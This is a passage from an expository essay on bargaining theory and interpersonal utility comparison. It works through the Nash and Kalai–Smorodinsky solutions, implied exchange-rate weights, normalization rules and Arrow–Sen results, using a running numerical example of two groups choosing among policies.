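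INET bases its case against the textbook on this equation, which compares one person's ratio of marginal utility to total gain with the other's, rather than comparing their marginal utilities directly. INET describes the Nash solution as sorting utility functions into classes, where functions that differ only in zero and unit belong to the same class. The division of the cake depends on which class each person's function belongs to, which is why INET calls it a comparison of persons.

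The comparison in the equation is like one between salaries in different currencies. Suppose one employee earns $50,000 a year and another earns 6 million yen, and each gets a 2 percent raise. The raises are proportionally equal whatever the exchange rate, but we need that rate to tell who got more money. Now suppose the employer can raise one salary only by cutting the other, and treats a 1 percent raise for one as balancing a 1 percent cut for the other. The employer is then trading $500 against 60,000 yen, which implies a rate of 120 yen to the dollar.

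That rate comes entirely from the two salaries. If the second employee earned 9 million yen, the same policy would imply 180 yen to the dollar, even though neither currency would buy any more or less. We can check the policy's rate against the market rate to see whether it overvalues one of the currencies, but the dispute that Robbins started is about whether any such rate exists between people's utilities.

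The analogy also shows why the disagreement point matters. Percentages make sense only when zero has a fixed meaning, as it does for a salary. In the equation, zero is the utility of no agreement.

Equal percentage gains in utility may not feel equal to two people. Weber's law, from the psychology of perception, holds that the smallest change a person notices in a stimulus is a fixed fraction of the stimulus. *Bargaining via Weber's law* (2024) applies the law to perceived changes in utility and shows that players who are susceptible enough reach the Nash solution in a single step. If two people noticed changes in utility at the same fraction, equal percentage gains would be equally noticeable to them. But this is an additional assumption about how both of them perceive utility, and their choices among gambles can't confirm it.

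INET also suggests that its argument applies to any rule that sets an expression based on one person's utility function equal to one based on another's. That makes the charge less damaging, because any rule that depends on both parties' preferences will respond to differences between them. Counting votes also lets the outcome depend on how one voter's ranking differs from another's, but nobody concludes that it compares the voters' welfare. To show that the Nash solution makes the kind of comparison Robbins objected to, a critic would have to show that the weights measure welfare.

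### Where the weights come from

The main reason to doubt that these weights set an exchange rate is that nobody chooses them. We calculated 1/6 and 1/8 from the gains at Q, so we had to know the solution first. Hart (1994), in *The Harsanyi Value*, describes the general procedure as assuming that the parties' utilities are comparable at certain weights, then requiring that these be the right weights at the solution they produce. This requirement makes the outcome independent of the units we started with. If we multiply A's utilities by 10, A's weight falls from 1/6 to 1/60 and the choice is still Q.

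Weights that fit in this way exist, but trial and error may not find them. Matveenko studies a process in which a society equalises weighted gains, replaces the weights with the rate of exchange available at the resulting outcome, and repeats. If A and B start with equal weights, they get 6.55 each. Near that outcome, B loses 8 units for every 3 that A gains, so the new weights are 8 for A and 3 for B. Equalising gains with these weights gives A 3.33 and B 8.89. The rate is different there, so the next round gives A 8 and B 2.67. The process then alternates between these two outcomes forever without reaching Q. Matveenko proves that it settles near the Nash outcome only if the efficient frontier is not too sharply curved.

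The weights also change when the available policies change. If we add the policy from the earlier comparison of axioms, which gives A 9 and B 7, the Nash solution selects it and the weights become 1/9 and 1/7. A unit of A's utility now counts for 7/9 of a unit of B's, down from 4/3, though no one in either group feels differently about P, Q or R. Adding a policy doesn't change how much A's welfare matters compared with B's, or how much A enjoys a unit compared with B, so the weights don't express either.

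The weights can change even when the outcome stays the same. If B could secure a utility of 2 without an agreement, Q would still be the Nash solution, but B's gain at Q would be 6 instead of 8, so the weights would be equal.

Kalai's proportional solutions show what fixed weights would look like. *Proportional Solutions to Bargaining Situations* (Kalai 1977) introduced this family of rules. Each rule keeps the parties' gains in the same proportion in every problem and selects the best feasible outcome with that proportion. The egalitarian solution is the case with a 1 to 1 proportion. Saglam (2012), in *Endogenously Proportional Bargaining Solutions*, calls Kalai's solutions exogenously proportional because the proportion comes from outside the problem.

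Suppose that someone decides in advance that A and B should gain in the proportion 6 to 8. In the original example this rule selects Q, just as the Nash solution does. But when the fourth policy becomes available, the two rules part ways:

| Rule | Choice from P, Q and R | Choice after adding the policy (9, 7) |
|---|---|---|
| Proportional solution, 6 to 8 | Q | Q |
| Largest sum with weights 1/6 and 1/8 | Q | The new policy |
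| Nash solution | Q | The new policy, with weights now 1/9 and 1/7 |

The new policy would raise A's gain by half, but the proportional rule rules it out because B would lose 1 unit. Whoever set the proportion has made a judgment about A and B. If we changed A's units, they would have to restate the proportion to keep the same judgment. The Nash solution contains no such judgment, so it can be invariant to changes of units, but its implied rate has no meaning outside the problem at hand.

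This is a good reply to the claim that the Nash solution presupposes a measure of welfare, but it doesn't show that the implied rate is a fiction. Market exchange rates also result from trade rather than anyone's prior judgment, and people still gain and lose at them. An arbitrator who imposes Q instead of R takes 3 units from A to give 8 to B, and is responsible for that choice even though nobody fixed the weights in advance.

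The weighted sum is also weak evidence that the Nash solution sets an exchange rate. Because the parties can use lotteries, every efficient outcome maximises some weighted sum of their utilities. An arbitrator who always picks R can be described as maximising a sum in which A's utility counts for at least 8/3 times as much as B's, but the arbitrator may simply have favoured A. Similarly, at any efficient outcome where both parties gain, some pair of weights makes their weighted gains equal. The Nash solution is distinctive because the same pair of weights maximises the sum and equalises the gains.

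The implied exchange rate can match a real one when the parties can trade. *The Geometric Importance of Side Payments* describes Alice and Bob dividing tokens that are worth much more to one of them, measured on a scale they share. Suppose there are 100 tokens, each worth $1 to Alice and $9 to Bob, and both are risk-neutral. If they can only divide the tokens, the Nash and Kalai–Smorodinsky solutions give them 50 each. Alice gains $50 and Bob gains $450, so the implied weights count a dollar for Alice nine times as much as a dollar for Bob.

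If Bob can also pay Alice, the Nash solution of the larger problem is for him to take all the tokens, worth $900 to him, and give her $450. The weights are now equal because the feasible set includes payments, which move dollars from Bob to Alice at a real rate of one to one. The rule hasn't changed, and nobody has told the arbitrator to value Alice's dollars and Bob's equally. A and B cannot pay each other in the running example, so their rate of 6 to 8 doesn't correspond to any actual trade between them.

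### Scale invariance when utilities are comparable

So far, we have justified scale invariance by treating utility units as arbitrary. Rachmilevitch shows that we can keep it even if they aren't. In the usual model, the same two parties face many possible problems, but he imagines a different pair of people for each problem, with utilities already on the correct common scale. Adding or equating gains within a problem then makes sense, and scale invariance becomes a requirement about how we treat different pairs.

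Suppose two people divide a pie, and their utilities measure what they would pay for their shares. If one of them would instead pay ten times as much for every slice, scale invariance and efficiency together leave the division unchanged. Rachmilevitch describes this as a principle of justice, since it prevents you from taking unfair advantage of a partner who happens to have a low willingness to pay, and protects you when yours is low.

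He also interprets scale invariance in terms of risk. Suppose that after the division, each person may lose their share through a misfortune unrelated to the bargaining. A 50 percent chance of loss halves that person's expected utility from every slice. Scale invariance then means that your chance of losing your share does not affect what I receive.

On this reading, an arbitrator might know that a policy benefits A ten times as much as B and still decide that this should not affect the outcome. That is a substantive moral position, and someone who thinks the arbitrator should help where help does the most good will reject it, as Peitler does when utilities measure willingness to pay. It is also a problem for the textbook inference, because we can't tell from scale invariance alone whether nobody can compare the parties' utilities or somebody has compared them and decided to disregard the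 result.

If utilities are comparable, an arbitrator can also use the egalitarian and utilitarian solutions as limits. *Fairness, Efficiency, and the Nash Bargaining Solution* (Rachmilevitch, 2011) considers rules that always give each party a payoff between those it would get from these two solutions. For two parties, the Nash solution is the only scale-invariant rule that does this.

The Harsanyi–Shapley weights explain why no other scale-invariant rule always stays between the egalitarian and utilitarian solutions. With weights of 1/6 and 1/8, both solutions select Q, so a rule that stays between them must also select Q. If the rule is scale-invariant, it must then select Q in every other choice of units too. The Nash solution does stay between the two solutions as the units change. In the original units, A gets 6.55 under the egalitarian solution and 6 under both the utilitarian and Nash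 solutions. If we multiply A's utilities by 10, the egalitarian and utilitarian solutions give A 0.97 and 9, converted back to the original units, and 6 still lies between them.

*Tempered Utilitarianism, Tempered Egalitarianism, and the Nash Bargaining Solution* presents a later result with a similar form. When the parties get more options, the new outcome must not lower either the sum of utilities or the smallest utility unless it raises the other. If we divide A's numbers by 10, adding the policy (9, 7) lowers the Nash solution's sum of gains from 8.6 to 7.9 but raises the smaller gain from 0.6 to 0.9, so the requirement allows the change. For two parties, this requirement again leads to the Nash solution.

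### Three or more parties

Both results fail for larger groups. In an example Rachmilevitch published in 2023, three people divide a cake, and each person's utility is proportional to their share. The whole cake is worth 10 to the first person, 6 to the second and 1 to the third.

| Solution | First person | Second person | Third person |
|---|---|---|---|
| Utilitarian | 10 | 0 | 0 |
| Nash | 3.33 | 2 | 0.33 |
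| Egalitarian | 0.79 | 0.79 | 0.79 |

The second person gets more from the Nash solution than from either of the others. The utilitarian solution gives them nothing because the first person values the cake more. The egalitarian solution gives them little because most of the cake has to go to the third person, who gets little utility from each slice. Rachmilevitch also proved that for three or more parties, no scale-invariant rule always keeps each person's payoff between their egalitarian and utilitarian payoffs.

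Harsanyi–Shapley weights also exist for three people. If we divide each person's utility by their Nash payoff, everyone receives 1 at the Nash solution, and no division of the cake has a total above 3. So the Nash solution is still both utilitarian and egalitarian on suitably chosen scales. But on a common scale that we have independent reason to accept, it may no longer be a compromise between the utilitarian and egalitarian solutions. An arbitrator who serves many groups therefore can't defend the Nash solution as such a compromise.

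In larger groups, a solution must also account for what some members could achieve without the others. Shapley's general method does this by applying the implied exchange rate inside every subgroup, as if its members could trade utility at that rate. Hart contrasts this with Harsanyi's method, which maximises the weighted sum only for the whole group. Alvin Roth and Wayne Shafer published examples in 1980 that seemed to show flaws in Shapley's method, and Robert Aumann responded to them. In *Nontransferable Utility Games and Markets*, Hart applied Harsanyi's method to the same examples and found that the difficulties disappear. In these games the rate helps determine how much each subgroup can claim, so it does more than describe an outcome after the fact.

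### Comparisons, exchange rates and welfare

Critics and defenders of the textbook claim often argue past each other because "the Nash solution compares utilities" can mean three things.

The Nash solution uses a comparison, because it depends on how A's proportional gains relate to B's, which we can learn from the groups' choices among gambles.

The Nash solution also implies an exchange rate, which at Q is 6 units of A's utility for 8 of B's. This rate describes the trade-off at one outcome of one problem, so an arbitrator can't carry it over to the next dispute between the same groups. Someone who objects to the trade-off also can't refute it by measuring welfare.

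The Nash solution does not require the two groups' welfare gains to be equal. Suppose an arbitrator imposes Q and later learns that A's gain of 6 is a far greater benefit than B's gain of 8. An egalitarian arbitrator who chose Q because he thought these gains were equal would have made a mistake. An arbitrator who used the Nash solution would not have misapplied it, because the rule never depended on the gains being equal. But that arbitrator also can't defend Q on the grounds that each group receives a weighted gain of 1. We chose the weights to make that true, and the same calculation would make the weighted gains equal at any other outcome from which both groups benefit.

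## Does measuring gains as a share of the best possible gain compare people?

The Kalai–Smorodinsky solution, like the Nash weights, puts the parties' gains on a common scale, but we can calculate its units before we know the outcome. We divide each party's gain by the largest gain that party could get, and then find the egalitarian solution. In the running example, we divide A's gains by 9 and B's by 10.

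| Outcome | A's share of its best gain | B's share of its best gain |
|---|---|---|
| P | 0 | 1 |
| Q | 0.67 | 0.80 |
| R | 1 | 0 |
| Kalai–Smorodinsky outcome | 0.71 | 0.71 |

The last row is the best outcome with equal shares, 12/17 each. The Kalai–Smorodinsky solution is therefore the egalitarian solution on a scale where 9 of A's original units count the same as 10 of B's. For this reason, Pivato (2007) calls it the "relative egalitarian" solution in *Twofold Optimality of the Relative Utilitarian Bargaining Solution*.

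*Fairness in Bargaining and the Kalai-Smorodinsky Solution* (Rachmilevitch 2011) uses the same scale in a proof. The paper considers rules that give each party at least the lower of its payoffs under the egalitarian and equal-loss solutions. In the original units, the egalitarian solution gives A and B 6.55 each, and the equal-loss solution gives A 6.27 and B 7.27. The Kalai–Smorodinsky payoffs of 6.35 and 7.06 meet the requirement. For two parties, the Kalai–Smorodinsky solution is the only scale-invariant rule that always meets it. If we choose units that make each party's largest possible gain equal, then equal gains are also equal losses, so the egalitarian and equal-loss solutions both select the Kalai–Smorodinsky outcome, and any rule that meets the requirement must select it too. A scale-invariant rule must then select the same outcome in all other units. With three or more parties,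 no scale-invariant rule meets the requirement.

The Kalai–Smorodinsky solution gives the same result as rescaling utilities so that A's best gain equals B's, then applying a rule that needs comparable units. The groups' preferences don't make those two gains equal. Rachmilevitch nevertheless counts the solution as free of interpersonal comparisons.

### Removing policy R

If R becomes unavailable, A's largest possible gain falls from 9 to 6, the gain from Q, while B's stays at 10. A lottery that yields Q with probability q and P otherwise gives A a gain of 6q and B a gain of 10 − 2q. As shares of their best gains, these are q and 1 − q/5, which are equal when q is 5/6. A's gain therefore drops from 6.35 to 5, and B's rises from 7.06 to 8.33.

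A small part of A's loss is unavoidable, because the original outcome included a 2/17 chance of R, which is no longer available. If we had kept 9 as A's unit, the groups would have adopted Q, the efficient outcome that brings their shares closest together, and A would have gained 6. The drop from 6 to 5 comes entirely from the change of unit. Q is still available and neither group feels differently about it, but it now gives A 100 percent of its best gain instead of 67 percent. B gets only 80 percent of its best gain from Q, so the rule moves the outcome in B's favour.

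The Nash solution stays at Q, but under the Kalai–Smorodinsky solution A has a reason to keep R on the agenda even if A never expects B to accept R. A could also gain by pretending to like Q less than it does. *Intertheoretic utility comparison*, a post about putting utility functions on a common scale, notes that every efficient method of doing so that isn't dictatorial is vulnerable to lying.

### The zero–one rule

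In 1953, the decision theorist Howard Raiffa proposed rescaling each person's utilities to measure how far an outcome takes them from a reference point, such as no agreement, towards the best outcome they could get. In the working paper *Relative Benefit Equilibrating Bargaining Solution and the Ordinal Interpretation of Gauthier's Arbitration*, Radzvilas (2017) argues that Raiffa's normalization makes relative gains comparable between people even if their utility numbers don't measure anything we could call welfare.

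The closely related zero–one rule rescales each person's utility so that the worst option counts as 0 and the best as 1. In the running example, it gives the same numbers as Raiffa's normalization because no policy is worse for either group than no agreement.

Fleurbaey and Zuber (2021), in *Fair Utilitarianism*, trace the rule's rather obscure history. Arrow discussed it in 1951 and credited it to Abraham Kaplan, apparently from a conversation. Luce and Raiffa described it in 1957 without naming a source, and later writers cite papers by Isbell (1959) and Schick (1971). Fleurbaey and Zuber add that one could date the idea to the beginnings of von Neumann–Morgenstern utility, because measuring utility with gambles usually starts by setting two options at 0 and 1. But that procedure doesn't justify treating one person's 1 as equal to another's.

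Arrow objected that adding an option can change somebody's best or worst option, and so change how the rule ranks the existing ones. Removing R has the same kind of effect. The rule also can't be applied when there is no best option, as when incomes have no upper limit and everyone always wants more.

### When people have different amounts at stake

Equal ranges would be a poor measure of welfare if some people have much more to gain or lose than others. Luce and Raiffa gave the example of a rich person and a poor person facing gambles over one dollar. The zero–one rule gives each of them a range from 0 to 1, although the dollar probably matters much more to the poor person. In the same way, A might depend heavily on the assistant while B finds it only a minor convenience, and the Kalai–Smorodinsky solution would still equate A's gain of 9 with B's gain of 10.

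Sen questioned whether the rule is the obvious choice for someone who wants to be fair. *Statistical normalization methods in interpersonal and intertheoretic comparisons* (Cotton-Barratt, MacAskill and Ord, 2020) quotes a passage from a 1970 book in which he pointed out that other scales are just as symmetrical. For example, we could set each person's worst option at 0 and make the utilities of all their options add up to 1. In the running example, A's utilities for the three policies add up to 15 and B's to 18. Dividing by these totals and then equalising gains gives A about 6.21 and B 7.45, instead of 6.35 and 7.06. Both methods treat A and B alike, so we can't choose between them just by requiring that people be treated alike.

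Hausman (1995), in *The Impossibility of Interpersonal Utility Comparisons*, reviews objections to the rule from Sen, the philosopher James Griffin and others. These critics share the intuition that two people can be at the same point between the bottom and top of their own rankings without being equally well off. Hausman accepts this intuition but draws an unusual conclusion from it.

Many economists and philosophers identify a person's welfare with the satisfaction of their preferences. If we take that view literally, Hausman argues, a person's utility only indicates how high an outcome stands in their own ranking. When the ranking is ordinal, we can compare only the top and bottom positions between people. When people have cardinal utilities with an upper and a lower limit, the zero–one rule is the one correct way to compare how well their preferences are satisfied. Someone at the bottom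 of their ranking has no preference satisfaction at all, so nobody else can have less.

This argument doesn't depend on fairness, unlike earlier defences of the rule. But Hausman finds the resulting comparisons implausible as comparisons of welfare. For example, people who are good at imagining bliss come out worse off, because any actual outcome is lower in their ranking. He therefore rejects the view that welfare is preference satisfaction. In an online discussion of Hausman's article, one participant objected that the rule would make moving a bacterium from its worst state to its best as good as doing the same for a human. Another replied that this follows only if bacteria have preferences that matter morally.

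Weintraub (1996), in a reply also titled *The Impossibility of Interpersonal Utility Comparisons*, disputes two steps of this argument. Weintraub thinks Hausman fails to show that the zero–one rule is the only way to compare preferences. Hausman also assumes that a conception of welfare is untenable if it doesn't allow ethically acceptable comparisons, and Weintraub replies that this standard would undermine other plausible conceptions of the good.

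Even if Hausman is right about the zero–one rule, the argument doesn't support the Kalai–Smorodinsky solution. Hausman's scale runs from the worst to the best option a person has conceived of, and Hausman distinguishes it from a scale that runs from the worst to the best feasible option. Withdrawing R doesn't change what A's members can conceive of, so A's unit would stay the same on Hausman's scale.

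Fleurbaey and Zuber raise another problem, using people who differ only in their attitude to risk. Suppose consumption can vary from 0 to 1, one person's utility equals their consumption, and another's is the square root of theirs. Both utilities run from 0 to 1. If both people consume the same amount, a little more consumption adds more to the second person's utility below 1/4 and less above it. If the second person were even more risk-averse, with utility equal to the fourth root of consumption, the switch would occur at about 0.16. Whom a utilitarian should favour thus depends on the exact shapes of the utility functions. The more risk-averse person also counts as better off at every level of consumption between 0 and 1, although we usually think of risk aversion as a burden.

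Fleurbaey and Zuber instead propose giving everyone's utility the same level and slope at the poverty line. If people are averse to risk, those below the line then always take priority over those above it. This is also a judgment about whose gains should count for more, but people can debate it directly. Dividing by the largest possible gain sets priorities between people too, but those priorities depend on which policies happen to be available.

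### Gauthier's relative concession

The philosopher David Gauthier made the Kalai–Smorodinsky solution central to his moral theory. In *Morals by Agreement* (1986), he tried to derive moral constraints from what rational people would agree to while each pursued their own ends. He defined a party's relative concession as the share of its largest possible gain that it gives up, and argued that rational bargainers would minimize the largest relative concession.

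At Q, A gives up 3 of a possible 9 (33 percent), and B gives up 2 of a possible 10 (20 percent). At the Kalai–Smorodinsky outcome, each gives up 5/17 of their possible gain (about 29 percent), and every other outcome requires a larger concession from one of them. With two parties, Gauthier's principle therefore always selects the Kalai–Smorodinsky outcome.

Gauthier held that his principle needs no interpersonal comparison of utility, because a relative concession stays the same whatever units we use for anyone's utility. Radzvilas describes the scheme as resting on interpersonal comparisons of relative concessions. These descriptions are compatible, because the principle compares A's 33 percent with B's 20 percent, and percentages, like the risk limits, have a fixed scale. We can apply the principle without knowing whether A's gain of 9 is a larger benefit than B's gain of 10.

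Gauthier can also answer the objection about stakes. His bargainers care only about their own ends, so B has no reason to accept less just because A needs the assistant more. But this answer makes it harder to explain why B should care about equal percentages. As we saw, B can overturn the Kalai–Smorodinsky outcome by demanding Q at a 10 percent risk of breakdown, and A has no good reply. To stop B, Gauthier must say that a rational person can't expect an equally rational person to make the larger relative concession. That treats 29 percent of A's range and 29 percent of B's as concessions of the same size. Treating the ranges as equal is now an assumption about rationality instead of welfare, and someone who rejects it could accept everything else Gauthier says about self-interest.

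Without R, A's relative concession falls from 29 to 17 percent, so A appears to give up less, even though its gain falls from 6.35 to 5.

Radzvilas adapts Gauthier's scheme for bargainers who know only how each of them ranks the possible agreements. In this version, a party's concession at an agreement is the number of agreements it likes better than that one, divided by the number it likes better than no agreement. If we exclude lotteries, both groups prefer two policies to no agreement, and each gives up one of them at Q, so both concede 50 percent. But if we list two versions of P that differ in a trivial detail, and B likes one slightly better, then B gives up two of three agreements at Q, or 67 percent. Hausman raises a similar difficulty for any attempt to compare people's positions in their rankings by counting options, since there is no single correct way to divide possibilities into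 separate alternatives.

### Rival ways to put utilities on one scale

Someone who accepts Raiffa's normalization still has to decide what to do with the normalized gains. The relative utilitarian solution, introduced earlier as Peitler's proposal, adds them up, so it selects Q. Amrita Dhillon and Jean-François Mertens named relative utilitarianism in 1999 and derived it from axioms that include a restricted form of Arrow's independence condition. Pivato describes the bargaining version as "effectively legislating" that one party's best outcome is morally equivalent to another's, and that their status quo positions are morally equivalent too.

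Pivato also provides an argument for adding the gains up instead of equalising them. He imagines an arbitrator who is choosing between bargaining rules and is indifferent between always giving A everything and always giving B everything. The arbitrator also prefers a rule that makes someone better off and nobody worse off, and treats lotteries between rules consistently. We can see how the argument works in the running example:

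1. R gives A everything and P gives B everything, so the arbitrator is indifferent between R, P and any lottery between them.
2. A lottery that yields P with probability 80 percent and R otherwise gives A 1.8 and B 8. Q gives A 6 and B 8, so Q is better than this lottery.
3. Since the lottery is as good as R, Q is better than R.
4. The Kalai–Smorodinsky outcome replaces a 2/17 chance of Q with R, so it is worse than Q.

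This argument depends mostly on its first step. An arbitrator who thinks the assistant is a lifeline for A wouldn't be indifferent between giving everything to A and giving everything to B. Pivato's other argument appeals to self-interest. If people expect many future disputes and are equally likely to be in anyone's position in each, the relative utilitarian solution gives them more utility on average than any other scale-invariant rule, on certain assumptions about how those disputes arise.

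Cotton-Barratt, MacAskill and Ord think the best and worst options are the wrong thing to equalise. They mainly discuss how to act when we are unsure which moral theory is true, but they say their arguments are also relevant to comparing people. Suppose Sophie can save her family only by lying to a murderer. She has 99 percent confidence in a form of utilitarianism that limits how good or bad things can be, where the worst possible outcome is as bad as ten billion lives of agony. She has 1 percent confidence in a theory that absolutely forbids lying. If the two theories are given equal ranges, lying is as bad on the second as ten billion lives of agony are on the first, so she shouldn't lie, even if her confidence in the second theory were only 0.000001 percent. If people were given equal ranges, someone who sorts everything into "acceptable" and "unacceptable" would have a similar advantage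 over someone whose preferences come in many degrees.

They want each theory, or each person, to have an equal say. One way to measure someone's say is how far their utilities are from complete indifference, where every option has the same utility. A's utilities for P, Q and R are 0, 6 and 9, and the closest list of three equal numbers is 5, 5 and 5. Treated as points in space, the two lists are √42, or about 6.5, apart. For B the distance is √56, or about 7.5. Making these distances equal is the same as giving each group's utilities the same variance, a standard measure of spread.

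But this result depends on how we measure distance. If we count only the largest gap between the two lists, we have to equalise ranges instead, which gives the zero–one rule again. Cotton-Barratt and colleagues favour variance partly because it also follows from an argument about voting power, measured by how much a small increase in someone's weight would improve the decision as that person judges it.

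They also prefer to normalize over every situation a person might face, rather than separately for each decision. If utilities are normalized separately for a decision between two options, everyone who isn't indifferent gets the same utility difference between them, so summing utilities is equivalent to majority voting. Majority voting can produce cycles. If three equal groups rank the options P–Q–R, Q–R–P and R–P–Q, majorities prefer P to Q, Q to R, and R to P. A scale that covers all situations avoids this and lets some decisions matter more to one person than to another. It would also stop A's unit from shrinking when R is removed. But an arbitrator would need to know how an outcome compares with every other option the parties could ever face, and they admit that we will often have very little idea of this.

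Nakamura (2025), in *Social Choice Rules with Responsibility for Individual Skills*, defends normalization on different grounds. Nakamura assumes that people's utilities are comparable and treats the most each person could achieve as a measure of their ability. If two people had the same talents and opportunities, a difference in ability reflects effort, and Nakamura thinks the harder-working person may deserve more. Scale invariance then means that someone whose hard work makes every outcome ten times as valuable to them should keep the full benefit.

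This leads to a family of rules that ranges from relative maximin to relative utilitarianism. The relative maximin rule makes the smallest normalized gain as large as possible, and it selects the same outcome as the Kalai–Smorodinsky solution whenever the feasible set is convex. Under the rules in between, a planner gives more weight to whoever has the smaller normalized gain, up to a limit. In the running example, the planner selects Q if the limit on the worse-off group's share of the weight is below 12/17 (about 70.6 percent) and the Kalai–Smorodinsky outcome if it is above. People who agree about the scale can therefore still disagree about the outcome because some of them care more about inequality.

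Nakamura's justification doesn't apply to every reduction in someone's largest possible gain. A's largest possible gain fell from 9 to 6 because a policy became unavailable, not because A's members became lazier.

To see how far these rules can diverge, suppose that R is unavailable and the groups can also choose a policy S, which gives A a gain of 0 and B a gain of 9. A lottery between P and no agreement already gives the same gains, so S does not change the set of feasible utilities.

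| Rule | Choice | A's gain | B's gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kalai–Smorodinsky or relative maximin | P with 1/6, Q with 5/6 | 5 | 8.33 |
| Relative utilitarian | Q | 6 | 8 |
| Largest sum after equalising variance over P, Q and S | P | 0 | 10 |

The last rule selects P because B's utilities for the three policies are close together, at 10, 8 and 9. Equalising variance stretches those differences until B's loss of 2 from moving to Q outweighs A's gain of 6. This version of the rule recalculates the scaling for each decision. Cotton-Barratt and colleagues reject it, but it is as scale-invariant as the others, so we can't use scale invariance to decide which of the three results is fair.

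### Sen's theorem and the use of reference points

In the theory of social choice, cardinal utilities turn out to be surprisingly little help without comparisons. Arrow proved in 1951 that when there are at least three options, no method of combining people's rankings into a social ranking can meet all of the following conditions:

- It works for every possible combination of individual rankings.
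- It ranks one option above another if everyone prefers it.
- Its ranking of any two options depends only on how people rank those two.
- No single person's preferences always prevail.

Sen showed in *Collective Choice and Social Welfare* (1970) that the result still holds if the method can use everyone's cardinal utilities, as long as it doesn't compare their levels or units.

The reason is that two utility numbers contain no information beyond their order. To rank P and Q, the method can use only A's utilities of 0 and 6 and B's of 10 and 8. We can turn A's numbers into 0 and 1 and B's into 1 and 0 by changing the zero and unit of each scale. We could also turn B's numbers into 1 and 0 if they were 10 and 1. So the ranking can't depend on how little B loses by moving from P to Q, and Arrow's theorem applies as before.

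Calling every such conflict a tie leads to a contradiction. Suppose a policy T gives A 5 and B 7. A prefers both Q and T to P, and B prefers P to both of them, so P would tie with Q and also with T. But both groups prefer Q to T, so Q must rank above T, and they can't both tie with P. The remaining possibility is to take sides, and Arrow proved that a method that sides with A in one such conflict must side with A in all of them.

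If units are comparable, a utilitarian can choose between P and Q by comparing A's gain of 6 with B's loss of 2. Bargaining solutions instead use other points on each group's scale. Once we include the disagreement point, we can say that B keeps 80 percent of its gain when the groups move from P to Q. If we also include R, we can say that Q takes A two thirds of the way to its best outcome. Changing the zero or unit of either scale doesn't affect these fractions. The Nash solution uses the disagreement point, and the Kalai–Smorodinsky solution also uses the ideal point.

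Both solutions therefore violate Arrow's condition about pairs of options. A solution can violate that condition and still satisfy Nash's independence axiom, which concerns only the removal of other options and allows the outcome to depend on the disagreement point.

Like a utilitarian's comparable units, the reference points determine how much A's 6 should count against B's 2. The information about each group comes from its own preferences, but no fact about those preferences implies that we should use these reference points or treat equal fractions as equally important.

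### Equal claims without equal welfare

Defenders of normalization can accept all this and still deny that they are measuring welfare. Fleurbaey and Zuber report that Isbell and the economist Uzi Segal both presented the zero–one rule as a requirement of fairness. They held that we should give the same weight to moving each person from their worst option to their best, even if some would enjoy it more than others.

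Luce and Raiffa's example of a rich person and a poor person could support this view. Suppose the two find a dollar together and ask an arbitrator to divide it. The arbitrator might give them 50 cents each because they have equal claims to it, without believing that the money matters as much to the rich person as to the poor one. Learning that the poor person would benefit more wouldn't show that the arbitrator had measured anything incorrectly.

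Cotton-Barratt and colleagues distinguish three things someone might mean by putting people's utilities on a common scale. They might be claiming that the ranges are equal. They might think that one person's range is larger but refuse to let someone with extremely strong preferences dominate every decision. Or they might believe that there is no fact about how the ranges compare, but still want a scale on which people can reach an equitable agreement. Range voting, in which every voter scores the candidates between the same two limits, can be understood in this last way. Only the first of these is a comparison of welfare, so objections about differences in stakes refute it but not the other two.

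The economist Edi Karni calls the principle behind such a rule "equal treatment of equal claims", but Fleurbaey and Zuber read him as holding that, in utilitarian theory, this principle entails comparisons of well-being that reflect moral values. On that view, setting the ranges equal is a comparison that we choose rather than discover.

The defender also has to say what each group has a claim to. If each group is entitled to the same fraction of the best gain that the available policies could give it, then A's claim changes when R disappears, and a gain of 5 is fair because each group gets five sixths of its best. But if the claims depend on what the policies would do for each group, withdrawing R is no reason to cut A's gain from 6 to 5 while Q is still available. The arbitrator has to choose between these accounts, and both are compatible with scale invariance.

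## Can equal treatment be defined when utilities are not comparable?

Nash's theorem and Kalai and Smorodinsky's theorem both rely on symmetry, the axiom that parties in interchangeable positions receive equal gains. Scale invariance makes this axiom hard to interpret, because it is unclear what "equal gains" could mean if A's unit of utility has no known relation to B's.

To deal with utilities that are not comparable, Nash calls a feasible set symmetric if there are *some* utility scales on which swapping the two people's gains in any feasible outcome gives another feasible outcome. The solution must then give them equal gains on those scales.

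The reduced version of the running example, in which the groups can agree only on P, R or a lottery between them, is symmetric in this sense. If we measure A's gains in units of 9 and B's in units of 10, the efficient outcomes lie on a straight line from (0, 1) to (1, 0). Swapping the two groups' gains turns a 30 percent chance of R into a 70 percent chance of R, which is also available. Symmetry and efficiency therefore select the even lottery.

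We can say the same thing without utilities. Each lottery has a mirror image, in which P and R swap probabilities. A ranks the lotteries as B ranks their mirror images, and the even lottery is the only efficient outcome that is its own mirror image. "Interchangeable" thus means that the two groups' patterns of choice mirror each other. It doesn't imply that the groups have equal stakes.

No choice of scales makes the full example symmetric. To make the groups' best gains equal, we have to divide their gains by 9 and 10 respectively. Q then gives them 0.67 and 0.80, but no policy or lottery gives them 0.80 and 0.67. Symmetry alone therefore places no constraint on the choice between P, Q and R, and each theorem needs another axiom to get from a symmetric problem to this one.

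### The imaginary problems behind the two theorems

Nash's proof, applied to the example, goes as follows:

1. Divide A's gains by 6 and B's by 8, so that Q is at (1, 1). Scale invariance permits this.
2. On these scales, no feasible outcome has gains that add up to more than 2, as we saw when we calculated the weights behind the Nash outcome.
3. Enlarge the feasible set to include every pair of gains that adds up to 2 or less. (Nash adds a large square with one side along this boundary, but a triangle works too.) The enlarged set is symmetric, so efficiency and symmetry select (1, 1).
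4. Take the added outcomes away again. Q is still available, so by independence it remains the solution.
5. Return to the original units.

In those units, the added outcomes include a gain of 12 for A with nothing for B, and a gain of 16 for B with nothing for A, though no policy offers either. The groups are interchangeable only in the imaginary problem that includes the added outcomes. The independence axiom then implies that the real problem has the same solution.

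Kalai and Smorodinsky's solution is (0.71, 0.71) after the groups' utilities are divided by 9 and 10. Its derivation from their axioms starts with a smaller imaginary problem, in which the only possibilities are this outcome, P, R, no agreement and lotteries among them. That set is symmetric, so its solution is (0.71, 0.71). Restoring Q adds outcomes without raising either group's largest possible gain, so individual monotonicity requires that neither group end up with less. No available outcome gives both groups more, so the solution remains (0.71, 0.71).

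The same symmetry axiom therefore supports Q in one proof and a lottery between Q and R in the other. People who agree that interchangeable parties should be treated equally can still disagree about which hypothetical problem should be used to solve the real one.

### Equal skill or no relevant differences

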